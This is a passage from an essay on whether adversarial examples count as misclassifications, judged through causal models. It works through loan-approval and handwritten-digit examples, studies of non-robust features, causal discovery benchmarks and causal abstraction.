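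The choice of label also determines how we judge a defence. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* mentions a defence called analysis by synthesis, which models how each class produces images instead of learning to map images directly to labels. Binary-ABS, one of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, uses this defence. When people agreed that a digit had changed but Binary-ABS kept its old answer, that answer was right if the label is the digit the writer intended and wrong if it is the digit people read.

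The clinic example has the same ambiguity as the loan officer's verdict in the bank example. If the label is the doctor's diagnosis, a model that the drug misleads may count as correct, because the drug has misled the doctor too.

### Invisible patterns that predict the class

Attacks on photographs exploit patterns that people don't notice. These patterns might be real signs of the class, as a fever is a sign of disease, or quirks of a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many are real signs.

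"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature h is *useful* if its average product with the label, E[y · h(x)], is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker may alter each image slightly to make the product as low as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose some measurement averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and is rarely more than 0.02 from the average for its class. It distinguishes cats from dogs almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse the answer by shifting it by only about 0.1.

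To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

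The targets were either random or fixed for each original class, such as "cat" for every dog. Random targets make the visible features nearly useless for predicting the new labels. Fixed targets make them misleading, because a network that learns to call dog-shaped things cats will fail on normal photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
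| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. The result for random targets may be flawed because the alterations could add a little visible evidence for the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this could account for only a small amount of accuracy. The result for fixed targets is harder to dismiss, because there the visible evidence points to the wrong class.

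Five types of network learned from the fixed-target images with varying success. The better a type learned, the more often attacks designed for the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that type. One would expect this if different networks rely on many of the same patterns.

The experiment shows that invisible patterns distinguish cats from dogs in *ordinary* photographs. It doesn't show that a dog becomes a cat when an attacker adds the cat pattern. Adding the pattern changes a sign of the animal's class without changing the class, just as the drug removed the symptom without curing the disease. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that the class changes, and they say that people still recognise the original one. Their finding refutes the idea that the network must have been responding to meaningless noise, but the changed prediction can still count as an error.

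### Spurious signs and blind spots

*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) accepts that the patterns are predictive but proposes that they are spurious. In its example, images of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges, so a network may learn to count edges instead of recognising the whole shape. An attacker can then fool the network by adding a few faint edges, which is easier than redrawing the digit. The paper also objects that using attacks to identify non-robust features is circular, because it makes the claim that attacks exploit those features true by definition.

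They illustrate this with artificial images in which a geometric shape determines the class and coloured blocks are only correlated with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly altered the blocks. Tang and colleagues then trained a network to respond consistently when different parts of an image were in focus, as they are when the eye moves. Attacks had to alter the shape to fool this network.

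This works as a demonstration, but the researchers had decided in advance that the shape was the cause and the colour was not. For real photographs, they only assume that the invisible patterns are spurious. They also require a valid attack to leave the image's meaning unchanged, which assumes truth proximity. The final variable in their causal graph is the model's prediction, so the graph doesn't show what causes the correct label.

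Other work suggests that the term "non-robust feature" covers several different things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns entangled with visible features from dataset artefacts unrelated to them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that a feature combines a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless part. An attacker could then change the feature through its fragile part and leave the useful part intact. They argue that such mixtures can't explain their results, because a network trained on the altered images would then have learned nothing that works on normal photographs.

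*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the broader conclusion. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. This standard is stricter than accuracy on one classification task, since a pattern could fail it and still help to tell the ten CIFAR-10 classes apart.

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. The comparison with fever fails here because no pattern in ordinary photographs supports the new prediction,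 so even someone who accepts anticausal evidence has no reason to defend it.

### Lens flares and bird feathers

A pattern can also be predictive without belonging to the thing we want to know about. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) compares non-robust features to lens flares. A flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, but the camera's lens helped produce it, and nobody at the scene would have seen it. Buckner calls such a pattern an *artefact*, to distinguish it from both noise and a real feature of the scene.

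His own visual migraines are another example. In Germany he had them only when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days, because light flickering through the trees triggered them. The jagged shapes he saw were thus a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it.

But networks may detect real patterns that people can't see, just as many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in feathers that look dull to us. Buckner considers the possibility that AlphaFold predicts protein shapes from complex patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. If so, scientists would lose a great deal by rejecting every pattern they can't recognise.

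Buckner suggests using causal intervention to tell artefacts from real features. Taking migraine medication doesn't change the forest, so the jagged shapes fail the test. If scientists could produce a particular protein fold by manipulating one of AlphaFold's patterns, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. He adds that requiring every real feature to pass might be too strict. The test identifies causes, and some real signs are not causes. Lowering a fever doesn't cure the disease, so fever fails the test too, yet it is a real condition of the patient.

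Another of Buckner's proposals, *triangulation*, seems better suited to separating artefacts from real signs. It means studying the same thing with several different methods and trusting the patterns that keep appearing. For example, changing the lens may remove the flare even though the sun hasn't moved, but the fever will still show on a new thermometer. Five types of network could learn from the relabelled images, which is some evidence of this kind. It is fairly weak, since image networks have much in common, and Buckner warns that we don't yet know which design choices we would have to vary.

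He also doubts that adversarial images usually have a correct label. Someone made them to produce a disagreement between people and networks, so there is often no fact about what they "really" depict. This is plausible for images that a program generates from scratch. But when an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a panda, "panda" is still the correct label, whether the standard is what was in front of the camera or what people see in the image.

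Freiesleben follows Ilyas and colleagues but describes the same facts as a failure of learning. He thinks such attacks succeed partly because the model "has not really learned the robust concepts that humans use to distinguish objects". Ilyas and colleagues would agree that the model uses different features from people, but they point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose which changes ought not to matter.

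Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If the task is to predict what a person would see in a photograph, it is a fault to rely on a pattern that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing, even if the pattern predicts labels well in normal data. If the task is to predict how a protein folds, it doesn't matter whether people use the same concepts.

### Testing a sign under intervention

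Much of this disagreement would become an empirical question if researchers stated what the model should predict and which interventions it has to withstand. They could then carry out those interventions and test whether the feature still predicts the target.

In the fever example, the target might be the disease itself, confirmed by a blood test, and the permitted intervention the drug. The clinic would give the blood test to a sample of patients without a fever, including some who had taken the drug. If half of the feverish patients take it, 6.6% of those who arrive without a fever have the disease, compared with 2.4% if none do. Temperature is then a weaker sign of the disease, but still useful.

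Suppose the target for photographs is what careful viewers see, and the permitted interventions are all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Truth proximity seems to hold for most photographs at that radius. By definition, such changes can destroy or reverse a non-robust feature's connection with the label. Non-robust features therefore fail, and no further experiment is needed to show this.

The answer is open for a different set of interventions, in which nobody attacks the model but it has to work with new cameras, other lighting and heavier compression. Researchers could train a network on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images and test it on photographs of the same kinds of object taken under those conditions. If its accuracy fell to chance while an ordinary network's held up, the patterns would probably be artefacts of how people had collected the original photographs. If its accuracy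 stayed well above chance, the patterns would be more like a fever, which is evidence of an illness but not its cause.

Researchers can measure a protein's fold, which is the target here, without asking people what they see. They could alter the pattern in real proteins and check whether the fold changes as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the pattern isn't a cause of the fold, and the model's predictions for proteins altered in this way are unreliable. The pattern could still predict the folds of unaltered proteins very well.

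## Is part of a causal graph enough?

The causal judgments about the loan example assumed a known causal graph. A real bank has neither the graph nor its equations. Freiesleben acknowledges that causal models are extremely difficult to obtain, but he thinks that parts of the graph or some of the equations "might suffice in many contexts" to prove a change of prediction unjustified. When features have meanings, as the entries on a loan form do, such partial knowledge is enough for only some changes.

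### What each kind of knowledge proves

Two more changes to the applicant's circumstances help separate the cases. In change D, her income actually rises by €1,000, her savings follow, and she gets a pet. In change E, her income falls by €1,000, her savings follow, and she gets two pets. The model approves her in both cases, with scores of 6.25 and 6.45. She would default in both, because her income and savings add up to only 5.75 and 5.45.

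| What the bank knows | A: one pet | B: income rises by €3,000 | D: slightly more income, one pet | E: slightly less income, two pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets don't affect repayment, directly or indirectly | unjustified | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| The whole graph, but no equations | unjustified | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| The graph, and that more income or savings never hurts | unjustified | can't tell | can't tell | unjustified |
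| The full SCM | unjustified | justified | unjustified | unjustified |

To call change A adversarial, the bank needs to know only that no directed path leads from pets to repayment. It doesn't need to know whether income affects savings or savings affect income. But it does have to rule out indirect effects, such as a pedigree dog's effect on its owner's savings.

The whole graph identifies every irrelevant feature at once and shows which features may respond to a change, such as savings after a rise in income. But it doesn't show whether the rise is large enough to make her repay. If her income had risen by €3,000 instead of €1,000 in change D, she would have repaid, with or without the pet. The same features would have changed in the same directions, so only the sizes of the effects distinguish the two cases.

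The bank can still learn something about D by splitting it into two steps. With the higher income and no pet, her score is 5.75 and the model rejects her. Adding the pet gets her approved. These two forms differ only in the pet, so at least one of the decisions is wrong, but the bank can't tell which without the repayment rule. If people repaid from 5.7 upwards, the model would be right to approve her with the pet and wrong to reject her without it. The bank has found a fault in the model without showing that change D as a whole is unjustified.

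Knowing the direction of the effects is enough to judge change E. Lower income and savings can't turn a defaulter into someone who repays, and the pets make no difference, so the model is wrong about at least one of the two forms. Fluri and colleagues' bail test relied on the same kind of knowledge. Directions are less useful when effects conflict. If pets drained people's savings but also made them more reliable, the bank would need to know which effect was larger.

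The full SCM settles all four cases if the bank also knows what actually happened to the applicant. If the forms are truthful, one equation, the repayment rule, is enough because it gives the correct answer for any income and savings. The bank needs the savings equation only to predict what a rise in income would do.

### How large an effect would justify the approval

The bank may not be certain that pets are irrelevant. Perhaps dog owners keep regular hours and are less likely to lose their jobs. Suppose each pet adds b to an applicant's true score, so that she repays if I + S + bP ≥ 6. After change A, she would repay only if

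5.6 + b ≥ 6, which means b ≥ 0.4

The approval is therefore right only if a pet is worth at least €4,000 of income or savings. If b is smaller, or even negative because vet bills outweigh the benefits, she would default as before and the change is unjustified. To conclude this, the bank only needs to know that b is below 0.4, not its exact value.

A bound can replace an exact model because b can take infinitely many values but the correct decision can take only two. Many different causal models therefore give the same decision. To judge a change unjustified, the bank has to check that the correct decision stays the same in every model it considers possible, but it doesn't have to find out which model is true. If the decision stays the same in only some of them, the bank can't tell whether the change is justified.

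The same method works for change D. Suppose €1,000 of extra income raises her true score by at most 0.2, including the effect through savings, and a pet raises it by at most 0.1. Her true score is then at most 5.9, so the bank can tell that the approval is wrong without knowing either effect exactly.

Bounds are less useful near the threshold. If another applicant's true score is 5.9, a pet worth only €1,000 is enough to justify approving her. Bounds are also less useful when the starting score is uncertain. If the bank knows only that the original applicant's true score lies between 5.5 and 5.7, it has to show that b is below 0.3.

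The bound also has to hold for the individual applicant, whereas experiments usually measure averages. Suppose an animal shelter gives dogs by lottery to some of the bank's borrowers, and 80% of the winners repay their loans compared with 79% of the losers. If a dog never causes anyone to default, then having one changes the outcome for 1% of borrowers. Without that assumption, dogs might cause as many as 21% to repay who would otherwise have defaulted, while causing 20% to default who would otherwise have repaid.

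### Correct graphs with uncertain equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that this problem can remain however much data we have. They construct two SCMs that have the same graph and give the same results in every possible observation and experiment, but give different answers about what would have happened to an individual. For example, if a person's three features are 1, 0 and 0, and we ask what the third would have been if the first had been 0, one SCM gives 0 and the other gives K, a number they can choose freely.

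They conclude that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee the result of changing a feature, unless that feature affects no others. In the loan example, owning a pet affects no other feature, so the bank can predict exactly what the model will do when an applicant gets one. This guarantee covers only the model's decision, not whether the pet affects repayment.

Karimi and colleagues then tested what happens when the graph is correct but the equations have to be estimated. They simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, loan amount, income and savings, and recommended changes that applicants rejected by a model could make. The table shows how often the recommended change would have led to acceptance under the true equations.

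| Equations used for the advice | Linear model | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight lines fitted to the data | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Flexible curves fitted to the data | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| An average over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averaging method treats the equations as uncertain and recommends a change only if the person's predicted chance of approval stays above 50% with a large safety margin. This is much like using a bound, since the result has to hold for nearly all the equations that are plausible given the data. As a result, people have to change somewhat more than they would if the true equations were known. All these figures assume that the graph is correct, and they count a change as successful if the model accepts the person, even if the person gamed the model.

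Even the full SCM can leave a verdict uncertain if the applicant's details are slightly wrong. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, an arbitrarily small change in a person's features can invalidate the successful advice that requires the least change, because that advice takes the person exactly to the model's boundary. In the loan example, a rise in income of about €2,667, and the rise in savings it causes, bring the applicant to a score of exactly 6. If her true income is €1 lower than she reported, the model will reject her even after she follows the advice. In experiments on five datasets, changes of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation invalidated the advice.

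Their remedy for linear models is to aim for a higher threshold. Suppose the applicant's true details may differ from the reported ones by up to ε. An error in income counts 1.5 times, because savings follow income, while errors in savings and pets count 1 and 0.5 times. The safe threshold is therefore

6 + √(1.5² + 1² + 0.5²) × ε ≈ 6 + 1.87ε

For ε = 0.1, she has to reach 6.19, which takes about €3,900 of extra income. Someone judging whether a change is justified needs a similar margin around the true threshold.

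Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also use the causal model to replace the ball around x. They measure the size of a change by the interventions needed to produce it, and let the other features respond. The real rise in income (B) then has length 0.30. The higher income with unchanged savings (C) has length √(0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45, because it takes a rise of 0.4 in income and a second intervention that holds her savings 0.2 below the level they would otherwise reach. This measure is a better guide than the ball to what might happen to her, but it doesn't show which changes of prediction are errors, since B is the shorter change and the one that certainly makes her repay.

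### How a graph goes wrong

These results all assume that the graph is correct. An evaluator may reject a justified change if the graph omits a real path (a *false accusation*), or accept an unjustified change if the graph includes a path that doesn't exist (a *missed error*).

Hidden common causes usually lead to missed errors. In one of Freiesleben's explanations, people with children are more reliable and also tend to have pets. An evaluator who doesn't know about the children sees that pet owners repay more often, draws an arrow from pets to repayment, and no longer objects to change A. A hidden cause can also conceal a real effect. If pets helped people to repay but mostly poorer people kept them, pet ownership and repayment might show no correlation. An evaluator who left out the arrow for that reason would make false accusations.

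A feature may stand in for a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose a loan form asks for a work telephone number but not for the type of employment. An applicant gets a permanent job, which makes her able to repay, and the model approves her after she fills in her new work number. The number has no effect on repayment, so an evaluator who looks only at the form wrongly judges the approval to be an error. Adding an arrow from the telephone number to repayment would avoid this mistake, but the evaluator would then miss the model's error when it approves someone for giving a friend's office number.

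*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) explains that observational data identify a causal graph only up to a group of equivalent graphs unless we make further assumptions. For example, a correlation between pets and savings could mean that pets affect savings or that people with savings buy pets. If pets affect savings and the evaluator chooses the opposite direction, she will make false accusations, while the reverse mistake will make her miss errors. She can avoid these false accusations by condemning a change in the prediction only if the altered feature is irrelevant in every graph that fits the data, but she will then miss more errors.

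Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In the simplified loan example, all six ways of ordering income, savings and repayment fit the data equally well. But pets are statistically independent of the other three variables, so they are unconnected in all six graphs unless effects cancel out exactly. The bank could therefore condemn change A without knowing which graph is right. In Freiesleben's version, where pets and repayment are correlated, the bank couldn't settle the matter so easily from the data.

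Feedback is a problem because these graphs can't contain loops. Missed payments lower a person's credit score, and a lower score can raise her interest rate, which makes further payments harder. An evaluator who includes only the arrow from payments to the score will treat the score as irrelevant to repayment. But if a credit agency corrects a mistake and the applicant's score rises, she may get a cheaper loan and repay it, so calling the approval a misclassification could be wrong. Adding dates removes the loop, since January's score affects February's payment, which affects March's score. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) offers a method that allows loops and hidden causes. With samples of 5,000, the method found the correct graph in all 50 repetitions of a simulation, though real data may not fit its assumptions as closely.

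### Learning the graph from data

*Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Blöbaum and colleagues compared 19 versions of such methods on 14 real or partly simulated datasets with up to 46 variables. They measured accuracy by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds. A perfect graph scores 1. PC, a standard method based on tests of statistical independence, scored 0.45. The best of the older methods scored 0.52, and their own method, FoundCause, scored 0.53. Ignoring the directions of the arrows raised FoundCause's score to 0.71.

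Finding the direction of causation is difficult even with only two variables. On 102 real pairs with a known cause and effect, the methods got the direction right in 49% to 76.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Hidden common causes were harder to detect. Blöbaum and colleagues removed 15% of the variables from each of the 14 datasets and tested whether three methods could identify the pairs that shared a missing cause, which gave F1 scores between 0.05 and 0.09. A bank therefore can't rely on these methods to explain a correlation in its records like the one between pets and repayment.

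Part of a graph can be much more reliable than the whole. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) combines several methods and ranks the arrows by how well the methods agree. On the Sachs data, which record signals between proteins in cells, its five top-ranked arrows were all correct. On other benchmark networks, where it had to recover every arrow, its F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. This seems to support Freiesleben, but condemning change A requires confidence that a path is *absent*, and a method can be right about every arrow it reports while missing many others.

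The F1 score is also a poor predictor of how many verdicts will be wrong. If a method draws a direct arrow from income to repayment when the true path runs through savings, its F1 score drops, but income still counts as relevant. One missing arrow can lead to far more wrong verdicts. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) includes a more useful test. In its graph for Alzheimer's disease, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, and the paper checks whether each reconstructed graph keeps that path. If either arrow were missing, sex would appear irrelevant to the score.

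### Graphs drafted by language models

A language model can draft a graph from the names of the variables, without any data. Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Step-by-Step Causality* with four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they asked one direct question about each pair of variables, the graphs needed an average of 52 to 62 corrections (arrows added, removed or reversed), depending on the model. They then broke each question into shorter ones about independence, hidden common causes and direction, and had several differently instructed copies of the model vote on the answers. The average fell to between 31 and 41 corrections, or between 39 and 49 when the graphs included hidden common causes. Larger models would probably do better, but even the improved drafts contained too many mistakes for a bank to use unchecked.

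A language model's good results on well-known graphs may come from memory. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to list the arrows of Asia, an eight-variable network about lung disease that researchers often use as a test. The model reproduced it almost perfectly, leaving out one variable, but could reproduce little or nothing of the other networks. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) also found strong signs of memorisation in widely used graphs and none in new ones built from recent science. By contrast, *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that its own language-model method depended on memorised graphs. A bank's loan form is unlikely to match a published network, so tests on new graphs better indicate how a model would do there.

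The published graphs are also open to dispute. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested language models on six of them and warns that experts had to choose how much detail to include. Some of the models' arrows that count as mistakes may therefore be real effects.

### Testing a partial graph in practice

A bank could test whether its partial knowledge of the causal graph is enough by applying it to the prediction changes it wants to judge. It would list the graphs and ranges of effects that its experts and data don't rule out, then compute the correct answer before and after each change under all of them. Some changes would be justified under every possibility and some under none. The bank couldn't judge the rest without more causal knowledge. If the rest were 2% of the changes, it could send them to a loan officer, but if they were 60%, the partial graph wouldn't be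 much use.

The bank should then investigate the arrow or effect that would settle the most remaining cases. For pets, this might mean following up with the borrowers in the shelter's lottery. *IGDA* (2025) automates a similar choice, using a language model to select which arrows to test next. On two of its graphs, models with 8 billion parameters performed worse than chance, though larger models did better.

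This procedure can still fail if the true graph isn't on the list. The bank therefore also needs changes whose effects it can observe, such as a debt-advice programme that selects people at random. If the programme raises repayment rates by more than any graph on the list allows, the true graph is missing from the list. If the results fall within the predicted range, the bank has some reason to trust the list for the features that the programme changed, but not for features it didn't change, such as pet ownership.

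## Can a causal model be given for pixels?

On a loan form, each box means the same thing for every applicant, so experts can at least argue about whether owning a pet affects repayment. An image is also a list of numbers, but no expert has a view on what the pixel in row 14, column 9 affects. Adversarial examples first attracted attention in images, so a causal definition that worked only for forms would miss the central case.

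### No arrows between pixels

A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and so 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs that might be linked. A computer could check every pair, but it would find plenty of correlations and almost no causes. Neighbouring pixels tend to be dark together because one pen stroke darkened both, but blackening one in an image editor leaves the other unchanged. The correct graph therefore has no arrows between pixels, only arrows into them from whatever produced the image and perhaps arrows out of them to a person who reads it. All 784 pixels then have the same place in the graph, so it gives no reason to treat a change to one differently from a change to another.

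A pixel also has no fixed meaning. Income means the same thing on every form, but the pixel in row 14, column 9 may belong to the stem of one 4 and to the background of the next. If the writer starts three columns further to the right, every part of the digit lands on different pixels. An equation for how one pixel affects a reader would have to account for the digit's position, size and slant, and therefore for all the other pixels. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) shows that this matters in practice. An ordinary network trained on centred digits did badly on shifted ones. Adding vertically shifted digits to its training data helped with vertical shifts but made it worse at horizontal ones.

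Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels *constitute* the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. It would therefore be a mistake to add a variable such as "contains a horizontal bar" to the graph and draw arrows to it from the pixels. If one thing causes another, we can manipulate them independently, at least to some extent. We can give an applicant more savings without giving her more income, but we can't put a bar into an image without changing its pixels.

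Freiesleben has a similar doubt about his own proposal. He writes that causal models "might even be the wrong descriptive language" for features such as pixels or sounds, and suggests modelling the objects in the image instead.

### Describing the image first

Let τ be a rule that takes an image and returns a description of what it shows, such as the shapes of the strokes and how they join. A prediction change is then unjustified if

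τ(x) = τ(x') but f(x) ≠ f(x')

This works if the correct label depends on the image only through the description, so that c(x) = h(τ(x)) for some rule h. Two images with the same description then have the same correct label, even if nobody knows h.

The description must contain the right amount of detail. If τ returned the whole image, no two different images would share a description, and nothing would ever count as an error under the definition. If τ returned only the number of loops, a 6 and a 9 would share a description, and telling them apart would count as an error. Including the digit's slant in the description creates no false errors, but it means we can't use the definition to compare an upright 4 with a slanted one. A causal graph can make that comparison possible. If slant, stroke thickness and digit are separate variables and no path leads from slant to the label, the derivation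 for irrelevant features applies to slant as it did to pets.

Freiesleben refers to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's theory of such coarser models, set out in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). In this theory of *causal abstraction*, a coarse model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if two calculations give the same result for every intervention we permit. In the first, we intervene in the detailed model, work out what happens and then describe the result in coarse terms. In the second, we describe the intervention in coarse terms and work out what happens in the coarse model.

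In the loan example, let W be the sum of an applicant's income and savings, and let the coarse model predict that she repays if W ≥ 6. Setting both her income and her savings gives the same result in this model as in the full one, since repayment depends only on their total. Income alone would be a bad abstraction, because an applicant with an income of 3.6 defaults if her savings are 2.0 and repays if they are 2.4.

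Even W can't represent some interventions. Raising income to 3.9 and letting savings follow gives a total of 6.05 for our applicant but 5.65 for somebody whose background term for savings is −0.2 instead of 0.2. "Raise income to 3.9" therefore doesn't correspond to any one value of W. A modeller who wants to permit that intervention has to keep income and savings as separate variables.

Under the theory, a good τ for images can give two arrangements of pixels the same description only if they have the same effects. The theory doesn't include a method for computing τ.

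### What makes an image a visual cause

Chalupka and colleagues go further and define the description in terms of experiments. They start with some behaviour T that an image can influence, for instance whether a person presses a button. Their *visual manipulation*, man(I = i), replaces the image with image i and leaves everything else in the world alone. Two images belong to the same *causal class* if

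P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

so that showing one has the same effect on T as showing the other. The *visual cause* of T is the variable that records which causal class an image belongs to. This is a definition of τ that doesn't mention strokes, loops or any other feature that somebody thought of beforehand.

They contrast it with a grouping by prediction. Two images belong to the same *observational class* if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), meaning that T is equally likely when we merely observe them. A picture of a barometer predicts the weather, but repainting the needle doesn't change the weather. The needle may, however, be a visual cause of whether somebody takes an umbrella.

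Their main example uses small images with black bars. One hidden coin toss determines whether an image contains a vertical bar, and a second determines whether it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour T is more likely if the image has a horizontal bar, and also if the *first coin* came up heads. The vertical bar itself has no effect on T, but it reveals how the first coin landed. The percentages below are invented to fit this example.

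| Image contains | Chance of T when we come across the image | Chance of T when somebody makes the image |
|---|---|---|
| no bars | 10% | 25% |
| a vertical bar | 40% | 25% |
| a horizontal bar | 60% | 75% |
| both | 90% | 75% |

The last column averages over the coin, because drawing a vertical bar doesn't change how the coin landed. For an image without a horizontal bar, this gives the average of 10% and 40%, which is 25%. There are four observational classes but only two causal ones, and the horizontal bar is the visual cause. Chalupka and colleagues use the term *spurious correlate* for whatever separates the observational classes within one causal class, which here is the vertical bar. They prove that the visual cause and the spurious correlate together contain everything in the image that helps to predict T.

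In this table the causal classes are unions of observational ones. By their *Causal Coarsening Theorem*, this is almost always so. Among all the data-generating models that lead to given observational classes, the exceptions have measure zero. We get an exception if we change both the 40% and the 60% to 50%. Two different effects then happen to produce the same probability, so an image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar are in the same observational class. But making the first image gives a 30% chance of T, and making the second gives 70%.

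There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images with 28 × 28 pixels, far too many to test the effect of each. If we already know the observational classes, we need to test only one image from each class. In the bar example, we would need only four images, each shown often enough to estimate a probability. Chalupka and colleagues also propose a program that learns to alter an image so that its visual cause changes, choosing informative experiments as it learns. They test their methods on synthetic and real data.

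The framework assumes that T comes after the image and isn't represented in it, so it fits the digit that a person reads but not the digit that the writer intended. If T is a labeller's answer and the labeller sees only the image, no hidden variable affects both the image and the answer. Observing an image and creating it then give the same probabilities for each answer, so the observational and causal classes coincide. The theorem doesn't help in this case, because the visual cause of an image x' is the set of probabilities with which labellers would give each answer to x', and that is the missing label.

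### The missing label comes back

This is an instance of a general objection. A useful τ has to give a photograph the same description with or without invisible noise, and a different description when somebody redraws a 3 as an 8. Anything that did this reliably would be the robust perceiver researchers have been trying to build, because applying the rule h to its output would give a classifier with no adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues' proof that a perfect distance measure is as hard to find as a perfect classifier supports this objection.

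If τ is a trained network, attackers can target it too. If noise changes τ's description of a panda image, the original and noisy images no longer share a description, so the definition does not apply when f changes its prediction. If an attacker instead finds a 3 and an 8 that get the same description, the definition counts a model as wrong for correctly telling them apart.

An evaluator has to get τ from somewhere other than the model under test. Freiesleben mentions that the later layers of image networks seem to pick out meaningful features, and that we might measure distances between images there instead of between pixels. But suppose we took τ from the last layer before f makes its decision. The prediction would then be a function of the description, f(x) = g(τ(x)), so two images with the same description would always get the same prediction, and the definition would find no errors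 in any network.

Freiesleben himself has doubts about these learned features because some of them respond to several quite different things, so closeness in such a layer may not mean similarity in any ordinary sense. He also points out that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals. A good distance measure should put them close together, so improving the measure alone would not stop a search for the nearest input with a different prediction from returning misclassified images.

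The objection is strong, but a τ that detects sameness doesn't have to supply the label. Somebody who can't read Georgian can usually see that two slightly different prints show the same letter, and the technician comparing two lung scans didn't need a diagnosis. Where labels need an expert and sameness needs only eyesight, the definition replaces a difficult judgement with an easy one. It helps very little with digits and pandas, because anyone who can see that two pictures show the same thing can also say what it is. In both cases a person still has to make the judgement, and a program that made it automatically would face the same attacks as f.

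### Listing what an attacker may change

Zhang and colleagues avoid needing a map from pixels by treating the whole image as one variable, X, with three causes. Y is the label, such as the digit. M is anything a person can manipulate artificially, such as the digit's position or rotation. Z is all the other causes, which an attacker can't alter, such as the writer's style. A valid attack is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged, so defining the valid attacks means specifying which variables the attacker may set. No path leads from M to Y, so the label stays the same by the argument for irrelevant features.

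Their classifier, deep CAMA, follows the arrows of the causal graph by learning how a digit, a style and a manipulation together produce an image. For a new image, it estimates how probable that image would be given each digit, then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each digit. If the test images contain a manipulation that was missing from training, a further round of training adjusts only the parts of the network that deal with the manipulation, M. This round needs no labels for the test images, but it also uses labelled images from the original training set.

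With this adjustment, deep CAMA classified shifted digits much better than an ordinary network, and it could learn the shift from only 1% of the shifted images. Adjusting it to horizontal shifts didn't make it worse at vertical ones. Under two standard attacks that slightly change every pixel, it was again more accurate than the ordinary network, and the adjustment raised its accuracy by a further 20% to 40%.

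Photographs were harder for classifiers of this type, which got fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so Zhang and colleagues used only two of the ten classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the unaltered images in these classes correctly, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. It resisted attacks better than the ordinary network, and the adjustment typically added another 5% to 8%, though it didn't help when one of the attacks altered the images most. These results are from 2020, and image generators have improved greatly since then.

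Zhang and colleagues say that, by their own definition, the attacks with small pixel changes may not be valid, because the attacker's choice depends on Y and could change the true class. But if Y is a cause of the image, like the digit a writer intended, noise added afterwards can't change it. The worry makes sense only if the true class is what people would read in the altered image, and their graph has no variable for that. The graph accounts clearly for shifts and small rotations, but it doesn't settle whether adding invisible noise is a valid attack.

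### Content, style and a perturbation

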